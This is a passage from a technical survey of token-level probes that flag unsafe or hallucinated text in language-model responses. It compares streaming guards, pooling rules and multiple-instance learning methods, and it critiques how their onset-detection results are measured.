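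The added openings could also reveal the onset. In the third tier, a background paragraph written by a language model is followed by another author's response, which often reads as if it were answering the question from scratch. A probe could learn to detect this seam, as it could with the foreign words in planted errors. The second tier also has a seam, but the seam is probably less abrupt because the continuation was written to follow from the opening.

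Kimi-K2.6 also helped label the training data for the Sing Team's own probe. The way it labels could therefore favour that probe over outside systems, at least on the larger benchmark, where no human has checked most of the onsets. This problem is less likely to affect comparisons among probes that the team trained on the same data.

### Training on partial responses

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use sentence prefixes to train a guard as well as to test it. Their dataset, StreamSafe, contains 61,500 full and partial conversations made from about 8,900 originals. For each unsafe response, they mark the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence. They keep the full response, along with up to two prefixes that end before that point and up to three that end just after it. They label the earlier prefixes safe and the later ones unsafe. A third label, "uncertain", is for prefixes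 that contain signs of risk but not enough evidence for a verdict. As in the other onset datasets, once a prefix is labelled unsafe, no later prefix of the same response may be labelled safe.

The software also splits text at commas and even at decimal points, so their "sentences" average only about ten tokens. For quality control, the researchers ran automatic consistency checks and inspected a subset themselves.

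SentGuard is a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that classifies the response so far after each new piece. Training on prefixes as well as full responses made it flag unsafe responses much earlier. The share it caught within two pieces rose from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest and from 67% to 90% on StreamSafe.

Yu and colleagues argue that a lower threshold can't explain the gains because they persist at later prefixes. But a lower threshold would raise detection at later prefixes too. Ruling it out requires the false alarm rate of the version trained only on full responses, which they leave out of their comparison.

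A more basic problem is that these shares count from the start of the response, not from the onset of harm. If the harm begins in the fifth piece and the guard fires on the second, the measure counts a false alarm on safe text as early detection. The false positive rate also excludes this error, because it covers only responses that are safe throughout. SentGuard's headline result, 90.5% of unsafe responses caught within two sentences, therefore doesn't measure how well it finds the onset.

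On StreamSafe, GPT-5.5 flagged 31% of unsafe responses within the first two pieces and 89% within six, while SentGuard flagged 90% within two. SentGuard may detect subtle evidence that GPT-5.5 misses, or it may be predicting from the question and the first few words that harm will follow. The test also counts SentGuard's "uncertain" verdicts as detections, which makes early flags more likely. Measuring from the point marked as the start of unsafe content would separate early detection from false alarms on safe openings.

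### Looking ahead before deciding

In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach to Qwen3Guard's judge, which must not consider what comes next. They point out that a guard may block a response at the word "overdose" in "how to overdose" even if the text is about preventing overdoses. When their basic guard flags a token, a second version of the model writes a short prediction of how the response will continue, uses it to reason about the text, and gives its own verdict. FreoStream blocks the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

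The training labels come from Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and from the source of each response. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B labels every token and marks where it would first raise an alarm. The source determines the final verdict. Answers to harmless but sensitive questions count as safe, and answers obtained through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) count as unsafe. The second model therefore learns to predict whether the whole response will justify an alarm raised at a given point. GPT-4o writes the predictions of how a response continues, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares them with the actual continuation so that poor ones can be dropped.

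The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded and how often the system refused harmless requests, averaged over four tests each. GPT-5 judged the outcomes.

| System | GPT-4o: jailbreaks that succeed | GPT-4o: wrong refusals | DeepSeek-R1: jailbreaks that succeed | DeepSeek-R1: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| FreoStream without looking ahead | 12.0% | 28.7% | 6.5% | 20.9% |
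| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |

*GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are the models whose responses the systems guard.*

Looking ahead removes half to three quarters of the wrong refusals and lets through hardly any more jailbreaks. This is good evidence that many alarms on partial responses are mistakes that the rest of the response would correct. It isn't evidence about where a response becomes unsafe, because the tests record only whether a response was blocked, not where.

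The token labels have a flaw that may explain the middle row. Wang and colleagues kept a response for training only if Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B had flagged something in it, but 2,948 of the 6,240 responses they kept (47%) come from sources they treat as safe. By their own final labels, those flags are false alarms. The basic guard still trains on these responses with Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B's token labels, which mark parts of them as unsafe. After this training, it refused harmless requests about as often as before.

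## Learning token scores from response labels alone

Sampling and judging thousands of continuations for one response takes a lot of compute, so several groups train probes with only one label per response and use the training procedure to infer which tokens are responsible. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, explain this kind of problem with an analogy. A locksmith wants to know what shape a key must have to open an office's supply room. Every employee has a key chain with one key that opens it, but they hand over only whole chains, and the locksmith can't try the door.

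The paper is about drug design. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and it is active if at least one of them fits a certain binding site. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule is active, but not which shape fits.

In the general form of the problem, the group is called a bag and its members are instances. If y_t is the unknown label of instance t and Y is the label of the bag, the standard assumption is

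Y = 1 if y_t = 1 for at least one t, otherwise Y = 0

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write the label of a bag of instances as Y = max y_t, where y_t is the label of instance t, so a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. For a safety probe, the response is the bag and each token's hidden state is an instance.

A good response label gives us much more information about the tokens than a bad one. If a fact-checker finds nothing false in a 200-token biography, we know that all 200 token labels are 0. If the fact-checker finds something false, we know only that they aren't all 0. Copying the response label to every token therefore mislabels tokens only in bad responses.

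Dietterich and colleagues tested their algorithms by predicting which molecules smell of musk. The best one, which was designed to identify the shapes responsible for the smell, was right about 89% of the time, while algorithms that ignored the ambiguity about which shapes those were did very poorly. Accuracy was measured on whole molecules, so an algorithm could classify a molecule correctly while attributing its smell to the wrong shape.

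### When no single token is harmful

The assumption works well for a wrong date but less well for many kinds of harm. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) gives the example of a picture that shows a beach only if it contains both water and sand. Likewise, the danger in the chatbot's sentence about the ex-wife comes from the combination of its words.

Tokens have an advantage over pieces of a picture, though, because a token's hidden state can reflect everything before it. A probe can treat "park", near the end of that sentence, as positive because it completes the dangerous combination. The assumption therefore holds if a positive label means that the text so far is unsafe, but not if the label is supposed to mark the words at fault, since those are spread over the whole sentence.

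*Safe responses matter* (2026), which presents a guardrail for models that also handle images, instead assumes that a response is harmful when "a sufficient number" of its tokens show signs of harm. That seems reasonable for harm that builds up gradually, but such a rule could miss a single wrong digit in a dose.

Some unsafe responses contain no unsafe token, such as an answer about medication that is dangerous only because it leaves out a warning. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A response that quotes a scam email to explain how to recognize it is safe, so under the assumption every token of the email must be safe too. Training on many such responses would teach the probe to ignore scam emails.

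### From token scores to a response score

To train on response labels, we combine the token scores into one response score, compare it with the label and adjust the probe. Let z_t = w·h_t + b be the logit of token t, meaning its score before σ turns it into a probability, and let T be the number of tokens. The common ways of computing a response logit Z are

mean: Z = (1/T) · Σ z_t

max: Z = the highest z_t

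top-k: Z = the average of the k highest z_t

attention: Z = Σ a_t·z_t, where a second small network computes the weights a_t

softmax: Z = Σ w_t·z_t, where w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

The weights in the last two add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax favours high-scoring tokens. The softmax behaves like the max as τ approaches 0 and like the mean when τ is very large. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the mean for its baseline linear probe.

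Suppose a response has four tokens with logits −2, 0, 1 and −1. The table shows how much each token counts towards Z. If we treat the softmax weights as fixed, this is also the token's share of the training signal.

| Rule | Z | Token 1 (−2) | Token 2 (0) | Token 3 (1) | Token 4 (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Max | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
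| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The max trains only the third token's score, raising it if the response is bad and lowering it if the response is good. The mean trains all four scores equally. Attention isn't in the table because its weights depend on a separate set of parameters.

Ilse and colleagues call the mean a bad way to combine instance scores. For example, if one token of a 200-token response has a logit of 6 and the other 199 each have a logit of −3, the mean is about −2.96, which corresponds to a 5% probability that the response is bad. The max is 6, which corresponds to a probability of more than 99%.

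The mean also allows a probe to learn from what is missing. If refusals always contain a phrase such as "I can't help", the probe can give that phrase a very low score and treat responses without it as harmful. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) proposes tests that catch models learning from the absence of a feature, which the standard assumption forbids. Failing a test proves that an algorithm is faulty, but a method that ignores the assumption entirely still passed one, so a pass doesn't prove that an algorithm is sound. With the max, a low-scoring phrase can't offset a high score on another token, but a later hidden state could still encode that no refusal has appeared so far.

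The max has a different weakness, which is that early in training there is little basis for choosing the right token. The span-max term of Obeso and colleagues has the same problem, but it is applied to short marked entities, so a wrong choice is usually only a few tokens from the right one. In a whole response, it could be hundreds of tokens away.

Attention lets the training decide how much each token counts. Ilse and colleagues compute the weights as

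a_t = exp(u·tanh(V·h_t)) / Σ_s exp(u·tanh(V·h_s))

where training sets the list of numbers u and the table of numbers V. They use the weights to average the instances' features and then classify the average. If the classifier is linear, this gives the same result as averaging the token logits with those weights.

They suggest using the weights as a guide to which instances are responsible, but describe them only as a proxy for real scores. This caution is justified because a high weight doesn't imply harm. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a logit of −4 is strong evidence that the response is safe. The weights also add up to 1 in a harmless response, so some token always has the highest weight. And because every weight depends on all the tokens, token 50's weight will change as the model writes the rest of the response.

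### Training on the highest-scoring tokens

HaMI, a method by Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, uses top-k. Earlier probes often read one fixed token, such as the last, and the researchers argue that the most informative token can be anywhere in the response. Their detector is a small neural network with two layers that gives each token a score, and k grows with the length of the response:

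k = ⌊0.1 × T⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. Training compares a hallucinated response with a correct one. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the averages of the k highest token scores in each, the penalty is

1 − S⁺ + S⁻

With S⁺ = 0.8 and S⁻ = 0.3, the penalty is 0.5. Training raises the scores of the top-scoring tokens in the hallucinated response. It also lowers the scores of the top-scoring tokens in the correct response, which are the ones that look most like errors.

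In the 200-token biography with a four-token wrong date, k is 21. Even if the detector ranks all four date tokens highest, the top 21 include 17 correct tokens, and training raises their scores too. The problem is worse when a longer response contains one short error. The method suits short answers better. In another group's tests on the same four question-answering datasets, the average answer had between 6 and 35 tokens, which gives a k between 1 and 4.

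A second term penalizes differences between neighbouring tokens:

(score of token t − score of token t − 1)²

In "born in 2002", where only "02" is wrong, token scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give a smoothing penalty of 0.50, while scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give only 0.03. Smoothing can suppress random spikes, and it makes sense for errors that cover several tokens. But it also rewards the detector for spreading a sharp peak over the correct tokens beside it.

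By default, HaMI also multiplies every hidden state by 1 + λP, where λ is 1 and P measures how consistently the model's answers have the same meaning when it is asked the question several times. The factor is the same for every token in a response, so it can help tell good responses from bad ones but carries no information about where the error is. Niu, Haddadi and Pang measure AUC over whole responses, so their results can't separate how well HaMI locates errors from how well it identifies bad responses.

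Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, explain why the multiplication helps. In their measurements, it lowers the logits of all responses, but lowers those of correct responses more. The average margin (how far the logits lie on the right side of zero) therefore grows if the ratio of correct to hallucinated responses exceeds 1/γ, where γ is the average drop for correct responses divided by the average drop for hallucinated ones. If γ were 2, the margin would grow if the dataset had more than one correct response for every two hallucinated ones.

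Their own detector avoids the repeated sampling. It turns each hidden state into a list of features and takes the highest value of each feature over all tokens:

v_j = the highest value of feature j at any token

Z = Σ_j c_j·v_j

where the c_j are learned weights. One feature may reach its highest value at a wrong year and another at a hedging word, and Z adds up the evidence from both. This can make the response score more accurate, but there is no longer a score for each token. We could trace which token supplied each v_j, but several tokens usually share the credit.

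Fujikawa and Sato also prove a result about why the max learns faster from rare evidence. Let s be the largest number of informative tokens for any one feature. The gradient measures how strongly Z responds to small changes in the detector's parameters. For a hallucinated response, the squared length of the gradient under max pooling, divided by the same quantity under mean pooling, is at least of the order of

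(T/s)²

With 200 tokens, 4 of them informative, this is 50², or 2,500, up to a constant factor, because the mean divides the contribution of the 4 tokens by 200.

This result depends on strong assumptions about the features, which must be exactly zero at every uninformative token and lie between fixed positive bounds at the informative ones. The max therefore can't pick an uninformative token when an informative one exists, so the assumptions remove the main difficulty in locating errors. In a real network, a feature may well respond to a correct word too. The result also compares the two rules at the same parameters, and the researchers point out that it doesn't prove that one shared model trains faster.

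Their experiments do support combining evidence from many positions. The detector's AUC is competitive with HaMI's on short answers, and its lead over probes that read a fixed position is larger on the long LongFact responses. However, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that averaging a ChatGPT-4o model's hidden states over all tokens did substantially worse than reading the last token alone. Both studies score whole texts.

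### Weighting each token's own loss

Cunningham and colleagues don't combine the token scores at all. Every token makes its own prediction of the label, and the softmax decides only how much each prediction counts in training:

L = Σ w_t · CE(Y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy and z̄_t is the average logit of the 16 tokens ending at t. They set τ to 1.

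We can compare the weighted loss with copying on the same four logits, leaving out the averaging over 16 tokens and treating the weights as constants. If the response is harmful, copying pushes the four logits up with strengths of 0.22, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.18, so the strongest push goes to the first token, which the probe scores as least harmful. With the softmax weights, the strengths are 0.03, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.06, so the first token is barely pushed up. If the response is harmless, the third token is the likely false alarm, and the weighted loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.47, compared with 0.18 for copying.

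This largely solves the problem of two texts that share a harmless opening. Suppose both have 20 tokens and share the first 10. The probe gives a logit of 3 to each token in the harmful half of one text and −3 to every other token in both texts. Each opening token then has a weight of about 0.00025 in the harmful text. In the harmless text, all tokens score the same, so each has a weight of 0.05, about 200 times as much. Per unit of weight, the harmful text pushes the opening tokens' scores up more strongly than the harmless text pushes them down, because the probe's prediction is further from the harmful text's label. But the total downward push is still about 10 times as large.

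The example works because the probe already gives the harmful half a high score. Cunningham and colleagues write that tokens with negative logits get negligible weight, but a token's weight depends on how its logit compares with the others in the same text. If the probe misses the harm and gives every token a logit of −3, all the weights are equal and training raises the opening's scores along with the rest.

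Averaging over 16 tokens also blurs the location of a high score, so it would be a poor choice for highlighting a wrong date. If the date's four tokens each score 8 points above their surroundings, the average rises by only 2 and doesn't return to normal until 16 tokens after the date. Cunningham and colleagues want this smoothing because they expect real harm to show over a run of tokens and don't want one stray spike to block a response.

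The *SingProbe Technical Report* objects to the weights themselves. At the start of training, a token may have a high logit for no good reason, get a large weight and, if the response is harmful, be pushed higher still. The Sing Team therefore computes the weights from the predicted probabilities p_t = σ(z_t) and adds a factor β:

weight of token t = exp(β·p_t/θ) / Σ_s exp(β·p_s/θ)

β = (standard deviation of the predictions)/κ, but at most 1

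The temperature θ and the constant κ are hyperparameters. The standard deviation covers all tokens in a training batch. When the probe gives them all nearly the same probability, β is close to 0 and the weights are nearly equal, so the method is effectively the same as copying. As the predictions spread out, β rises and the high-risk tokens count for more.

Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the temperature matters a great deal. With β = 1 and θ = 1, our four tokens get weights of 0.18, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.21, which is close to copying. With θ = 0.1, the third token gets a weight of 0.90.

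Starting with equal weights makes early training steadier, but it means that when the weighting begins, the probe has learned which tokens to score high from copied response labels. If it has by then learned to associate harm with a word that merely accompanies it, the weighting will strengthen that association.

### Rules about order and similarity

Kelp takes its extra information from the order of the tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, assume that a harmful response starts out harmless and stays harmful once it has become so. They train the first 10 tokens of every response as harmless and the last 10 with the response label. For the tokens in between, one term penalizes every change in the score from one token to the next, and another is meant to penalize every fall. (The printed formula appears to penalize rises in the harmful score, which contradicts the text and is probably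 a misprint.)

These terms encourage a single rise but don't determine where it happens. Suppose the score goes from −3 to 3 somewhere in a 200-token response. The changes add up to 6 whether the score jumps at token 61, jumps at token 150 or climbs evenly throughout. The other term is 0 in each case because the score never falls. The detector has to infer the position from the hidden states, using whatever pattern lets it fit the first and last 10 tokens of many different responses. This may partly explain why Kelp was the best of the Sing Team's four methods on whole responses and the worst on tokens.

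The fixed labels at the two ends can also be wrong. If a response gives a harmful instruction in its first sentence, some of the first 10 labels are false. If a harmful response has fewer than 20 tokens, the two groups overlap and some tokens are trained towards both labels. If a harmful response ends with harmless text, such as an omelette recipe, labelling the last 10 tokens harmful is correct when everything from the onset of harm onwards counts as unsafe, but wrong when the probe is supposed to mark only the harmful words.

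Kelp's detector also has a memory, which it starts from a summary of the user's question and updates with each token. The memory helps when harm builds up over several sentences, but it can also easily keep the score high after the text that raised it has passed.

ShieldHead uses similarity between tokens. Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldHead*, begin by copying the label to every token and then correct the labels during training. They keep one typical hidden state, called a prototype, for safe tokens and one for unsafe tokens. Each prototype is a moving average of the hidden states that the classifier assigns to that class most confidently. At each step, the method compares a token with both prototypes, converts the similarities into a probability q of being unsafe, and updates the label:

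new label = m × old label + (1 − m) × q

The constant m falls from 0.98 to 0.5 during training. Suppose the word "the" in a harmful response starts with a label of 1, and the prototypes give q = 0.2. With m at 0.98, the label is about 0.98 after one update and about 0.49 after 50. With m at 0.5, the label falls to 0.6 after one update.

This can remove labels that are obviously wrong, because words like "the" also occur in safe responses. But the classifier chooses the examples that define the prototypes, and the prototypes then correct the labels that train the classifier, so this process can reinforce the classifier's confident mistakes.

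Xuan and colleagues are among the few who checked such a method, ShieldHead, against human token labels. Two annotators labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 exchanges, 15 of them safe, and marked every token after the first unsafe one in a sentence as unsafe. ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. Since 1,745 of the tokens were unsafe, flagging every token would give an F1 of 78.6%. If the F1 is for the unsafe class, the two scores imply that ShieldHead found about 94% of the unsafe tokens and wrongly flagged about half of the safe ones.

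### Choosing features without training a probe

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to the hidden states of Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a model that judges complete responses. It uses no token labels and doesn't train a classifier on the tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognizable topic or kind of phrase.

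For each response in a labelled set, they record the highest value that each feature reaches at any token. They then score feature j by

s_j = (mean in unsafe responses − mean in safe responses) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

If a feature's highest value averages 3 in unsafe responses and 1 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, its score is 1. The 32 features with the highest scores form the detector. The risk of a new token is the sum of its values on those features, each multiplied by the feature's score, s_j.

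The paper calls the method training-free, but the response labels still determine its features and their weights, so it depends on the same information as the other methods. If unsafe responses in the labelled set are longer, for example, even a harmless feature has more chances to reach a high value in them.

To test the timing, Fang and colleagues had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, selected because their unsafe parts were easy to locate. They then plotted where each system first raised an alarm. The distribution of NExT-Guard's first alarms closely followed that of the first tokens people marked, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise alarms too early.

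However, matching distributions are weak evidence of correct timing. Suppose one response becomes unsafe after 20% of its length and another after 80%. A system that stops the first at 80% and the second at 20% is badly wrong both times, but its stopping points have the same distribution as the points where the responses become unsafe. A stronger test would measure the distance between these two points in each response.

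### What response labels can determine

In principle, response labels can be enough. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) shows that learning from bags can be reduced to ordinary learning with one-sided label noise, meaning that only one of the two classes gets wrong labels. The result requires all instances to be independent draws from the same distribution, as *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) explains.

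To see why, pick one token from each response and give it the response's label. A false token always gets a positive label, because its response contains at least one error. A correct token gets a positive label only if there is an error elsewhere in its response. If the tokens are independent, a share e of them are false and each response has T tokens, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − e)^(T − 1)

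When every token copies its response's label, a correct token is labeled positive if any other token in the response is false. The chance of this is the same for every correct token, whatever the word. If responses are 200 tokens long and one token in 1,000 is false, the chance is about 18%. False tokens are always labeled positive, so a probe can learn the difference even from copied labels. If one token in 50 is false, correct tokens are labeled positive 98% of the time, and the probe would need far more data to detect the difference.

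Tokens in real text are not independent. A hidden state depends on all the earlier tokens, and some correct words appear mainly near errors. These words get positive copied labels more often than other correct words do, so the probe learns to flag them.

Sabato and Tishby drop the independence assumption and show that the number of labelled bags needed to learn to classify bags grows only with the logarithm of the largest bag's size. Going from 100-token to 10,000-token responses only doubles that logarithm. But the guarantee doesn't cover classifying the instances within a bag. They point out that if every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance, every bag is positive, and a learner can't tell which instances are positive, however much data it has.

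Even with bags of both kinds, classifying bags and classifying instances are different goals. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) notes that the best classifier for bags is often not the best one for instances, partly because bags differ in size. A probe that wrongly flags one token in 1,000 is excellent by most token-level standards, but if its mistakes are independent, it raises a false alarm in 18% of correct 200-token responses and 86% of correct 2,000-token responses. A probe built to classify responses should be much more cautious about flagging tokens. If a response has five errors, the probe can miss four of them and still classify the response correctly.

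A probe can also classify every response correctly without ever flagging the tokens that contain the errors. Suppose every false answer in a dataset contains both a wrong date and the word "reportedly", and no true answer contains either. A probe that fires only on wrong dates and a probe that fires only on "reportedly" both have a response AUC of 1, but the second finds none of the errors. More answers of the same kind won't distinguish the two probes. Training may well produce the second, since one particular word is easier to recognize than a wrong date.

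A single true answer containing "reportedly" changes this. Under the standard assumption, every token in a true answer is correct, so "reportedly" can't be the error, and the wrong date is the only candidate left in the false answers. The same reasoning works with noisy labels but requires more than one such answer. The Sing Team uses similar contrasts in its training data. It pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topic that share much of their vocabulary, and pairs unsafe prompts with both refusals and harmful responses.

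Such pairs can't rule out tokens that come after the error. The hidden state at the full stop after a wrong date may encode that the sentence was false. Tillman and Mossing cite earlier work that found models summarize a text's sentiment at punctuation marks, and models could plausibly do the same with truth. A probe could then fire at the full stop of every false sentence and never at that of a true one. Adding true answers doesn't help, because their full stops have different hidden states.

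To distinguish a probe that fires on the full stop from one that fires on the incorrect date, someone has to cut the response off right after the date and label the shortened text. That text contains the error but not the full stop, so only the probe that fires on the date classifies it correctly.

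## Experiments that compare training labels

The *SingProbe Technical Report* contains the best-controlled test of how training affects which tokens a probe flags. It compares four probes that read hidden states from the language model Ling-3.0-flash. The probes share an architecture and training data, with one label per response, and differ only in how they use that label. The first copies it to every token, the second uses the softmax weighting of Cunningham and colleagues, the third uses Kelp's rules about the order of the scores, and the fourth, SingProbe, uses the Sing Team's own variant of softmax weighting.

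| Training method | Response AUC, average | Token AUC, average | Token AUC, SingStreamBench | Token AUC, larger version | Token AUC, FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.974 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Softmax weighting | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| Kelp | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 |
| SingProbe | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

*The averages cover all three test sets.*

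Kelp performs best on responses and worst on tokens, where it is only slightly behind copying. On SingStreamBench, Kelp's rules raise response AUC from copying's 0.968 to 0.994 but don't raise token AUC, so choosing Kelp over copying for its response AUC would not improve localization. The two weighted methods, SingProbe and softmax weighting, improve both measures, and neither is clearly better. SingProbe leads on SingStreamBench, softmax weighting leads on the larger version, and their average token AUCs differ by 0.0003.

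People checked only the 210 samples in SingStreamBench. If half of those are unsafe, response AUC compares 105 × 105 = 11,025 pairs, and Kelp's lead over SingProbe (0.9936 against 0.9922) equals about 15 pairs. One badly scored response could account for that lead. Token AUC uses far more items, but tokens from the same response are so alike that the effective sample size is closer to 210. On FineHarm, whose word labels the team considers noisy, copying has the lowest token AUC, and all four methods are within 0.01 of each other.

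The ranking on responses also depends on the test. On eight ordinary response benchmarks, scored by F1, SingProbe comes first, softmax weighting second and Kelp third. The team trained Kelp's objective on the team's own architecture, so Kelp's result reflects its training rules and not the memory in the original detector.

The team ran Qwen3Guard-Stream, whose labels come from sampled continuations, on the same three test sets. Its best version averages 0.899 on tokens, below even the probe trained on copied labels. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model with its own training data and a different convention for placing the onset, so its lower score isn't evidence that copied labels beat labels from continuations.

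### Why the ranking can reverse

Researchers in multiple-instance learning encountered this problem before anyone trained safety probes this way. *Instance-level accuracy versus bag-level accuracy in multi-instance learning* (Vanwinckelen, Tragante do Ó and colleagues, 2016) studies how the two accuracies relate, and *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference* (Vanwinckelen, 2017) works through the mathematics.

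In terms of tokens, let a be the share of bad tokens that a probe flags and g the share of good tokens that it leaves alone. If its mistakes are independent, it classifies a good response of n tokens correctly with probability

gⁿ

and a bad response with n good and m bad tokens with probability

1 − gⁿ(1 − a)ᵐ

Response length therefore affects accuracy on responses but not accuracy on tokens. Vanwinckelen's example compares two classifiers on the same instances (here, tokens), which are divided into bags (responses) in two ways to make two collections. In both collections, half the responses are bad and one token in seven is bad. Good responses have five tokens and bad ones have two in collection 1, while good responses have one token and bad ones have six in collection 2.

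| Probe | Token accuracy | Response accuracy, collection 1 | Response accuracy, collection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, g = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| a = 0.2, g = 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The probe with a = 0.9 is much worse on tokens but better on the responses in collection 1. It flags nearly every response, so it is right about nearly all the bad ones. The other probe is right about only 44% of the bad responses and 17% of the good ones. Token accuracy and response accuracy were positively correlated, but the correlation was well below 1. The same was true of AUC.

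Response length also affects token-level AUC, which pools tokens from all responses. A 2,000-token response has ten times the weight of a 200-token one, while in response-level AUC they have equal weight.

Vanwinckelen mainly recommends building datasets with known instance labels. *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) observes that only a few studies test instance predictions against such labels.

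### Why copied labels do so little damage

A token AUC of 0.923 is surprisingly high if most copied labels in a bad response can be wrong. *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) offers an explanation. Let c(x) be the probability that an occurrence of instance x in the training data comes from a positive bag. A positive instance occurs only in positive bags, so its c(x) is 1. Doran and Ray assume that at least a fraction γ of every negative instance's occurrences are in negative bags, so its c(x) is at most 1 − γ.

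A classifier trained on copied labels learns to estimate c(x). Suppose γ is 0.1 and the harmless word "knife" comes from a harmful response 90% of the time, so its c(x) is 0.9. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flags it. But if every estimate is within 0.05 of the true c(x), "knife" scores below 0.95 and every harmful token scores above 0.95. The ranking is perfect even though the accuracy at the usual threshold is poor. Doran and Ray found the same pattern on real and synthetic data with instance labels, where copying gave poor accuracy but often a very good AUC.

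Unlike Blum and Kalai's result, this one doesn't require all instances to be independent draws from one distribution, but it can require a lot of data. The number of examples that Doran and Ray prove sufficient grows with 1/(εγp)⁴, where ε is the allowed error in AUC and p is the share of the rarer class. Halving γ multiplies that number by at least 16. This is only an upper bound on the data needed, but it shows why harmless text that rarely occurs in safe responses is a problem.

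The condition fails completely when a harmless token's hidden state occurs only in bad responses, as with the full stop after a wrong date. Copying then gives the full stop the same score as the date. This is a mistake only if the labels mark the errors themselves.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that coarse labels work well. To remove medical knowledge from a language model's training data, they trained linear probes to recognize medical tokens. For the token labels, they ran the text through another model and used a sparse autoencoder to label a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. For the coarse labels, Claude Sonnet 4 classified whole sentences or whole documents, and each token got the label of the sentence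 or document it was in.

The probes trained on coarse labels did only slightly worse than the probe trained on token labels when tested on token labels. The test even favours that probe, because the same autoencoder method produced its training and test data, so both contain any systematic mistakes the method makes.

But medical content is much easier to locate than a wrong date. A medical topic usually fills whole passages, so copying a document's label to each of its tokens gets far more of them right. The training data also had equal numbers of medical and other tokens, and the probes read the text in both directions, which a probe can't do while the model is still writing.

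In another of their tests, a small classifier labelled new data to train a larger one. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one when both classified individual tokens, but less accurate when both classified whole documents. A token classifier can therefore average out some of the mistakes in its training labels.

### Labels for single words in short answers

*Try training token-level probes* compares four ways to train probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The training data consists of pairs of short answers to the same question, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London". The researcher trained probes on the average hidden state of each answer, on the last token's hidden state, on every token with the answer's label copied to it, and on every token with its own label.

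For the individual labels, Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the false tokens in about 150 false answers. It left tokens out in around 10% of the answers and marked every token as neutral in around 30%. The researcher dropped both groups, which left about 100 answers. Every answer was written to be false, so Haiku missed the error in each answer it marked as entirely neutral. With those answers dropped, neither the training data nor the test data includes the errors that were hardest for Haiku to detect.

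On most of the held-out answers shown, the probe trained on individual labels gave the wrong word a high score and the correct answer a low one, though it failed on the examples about Warsaw and Sofia. The probe trained on averages gave high scores to the wrong tokens. Its highest-scoring token was the same in the true and false answers, so the error can't have caused the peak.

The probe worked only partly on a few statements that weren't answers to questions. It sometimes fired on numbers and had trouble with names that spanned several tokens, which Haiku had labelled inconsistently. The researcher used the test set to choose the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights), although this seemed to make little difference.

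Copied labels did badly in this experiment, but that doesn't contradict the Sing Team's result. The probe's accuracy was apparently measured against the copied labels. The Paris and London answers are eleven words each and share the first ten, with opposite labels, so the probe must get one copy of each shared word wrong. Its accuracy can't exceed 12 of 22 words, or 55%, even if it detects the wrong city perfectly. The post omits this probe from its pictures of token scores, so there is no evidence of where it fired.

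The individual labels would also make a high token AUC easy to reach. A probe could give a high score to the last word of each answer and a low score to everything else. "London" would then tie with "Paris" and score higher than the other 20 words, giving an AUC of 20.5/21, or 0.98, even though the probe can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Comparing the true and false answers side by side, as the post does, reveals this problem. So does Obeso and colleagues' scoring, which compares false names and dates only with correct ones.

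The probe trained on individual labels also classified whole answers better than the probe trained on averages, even though it trained on only 114 statements and the other trained on more than 600. The two probes were tested on different answers, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Training on short answers to save on labels

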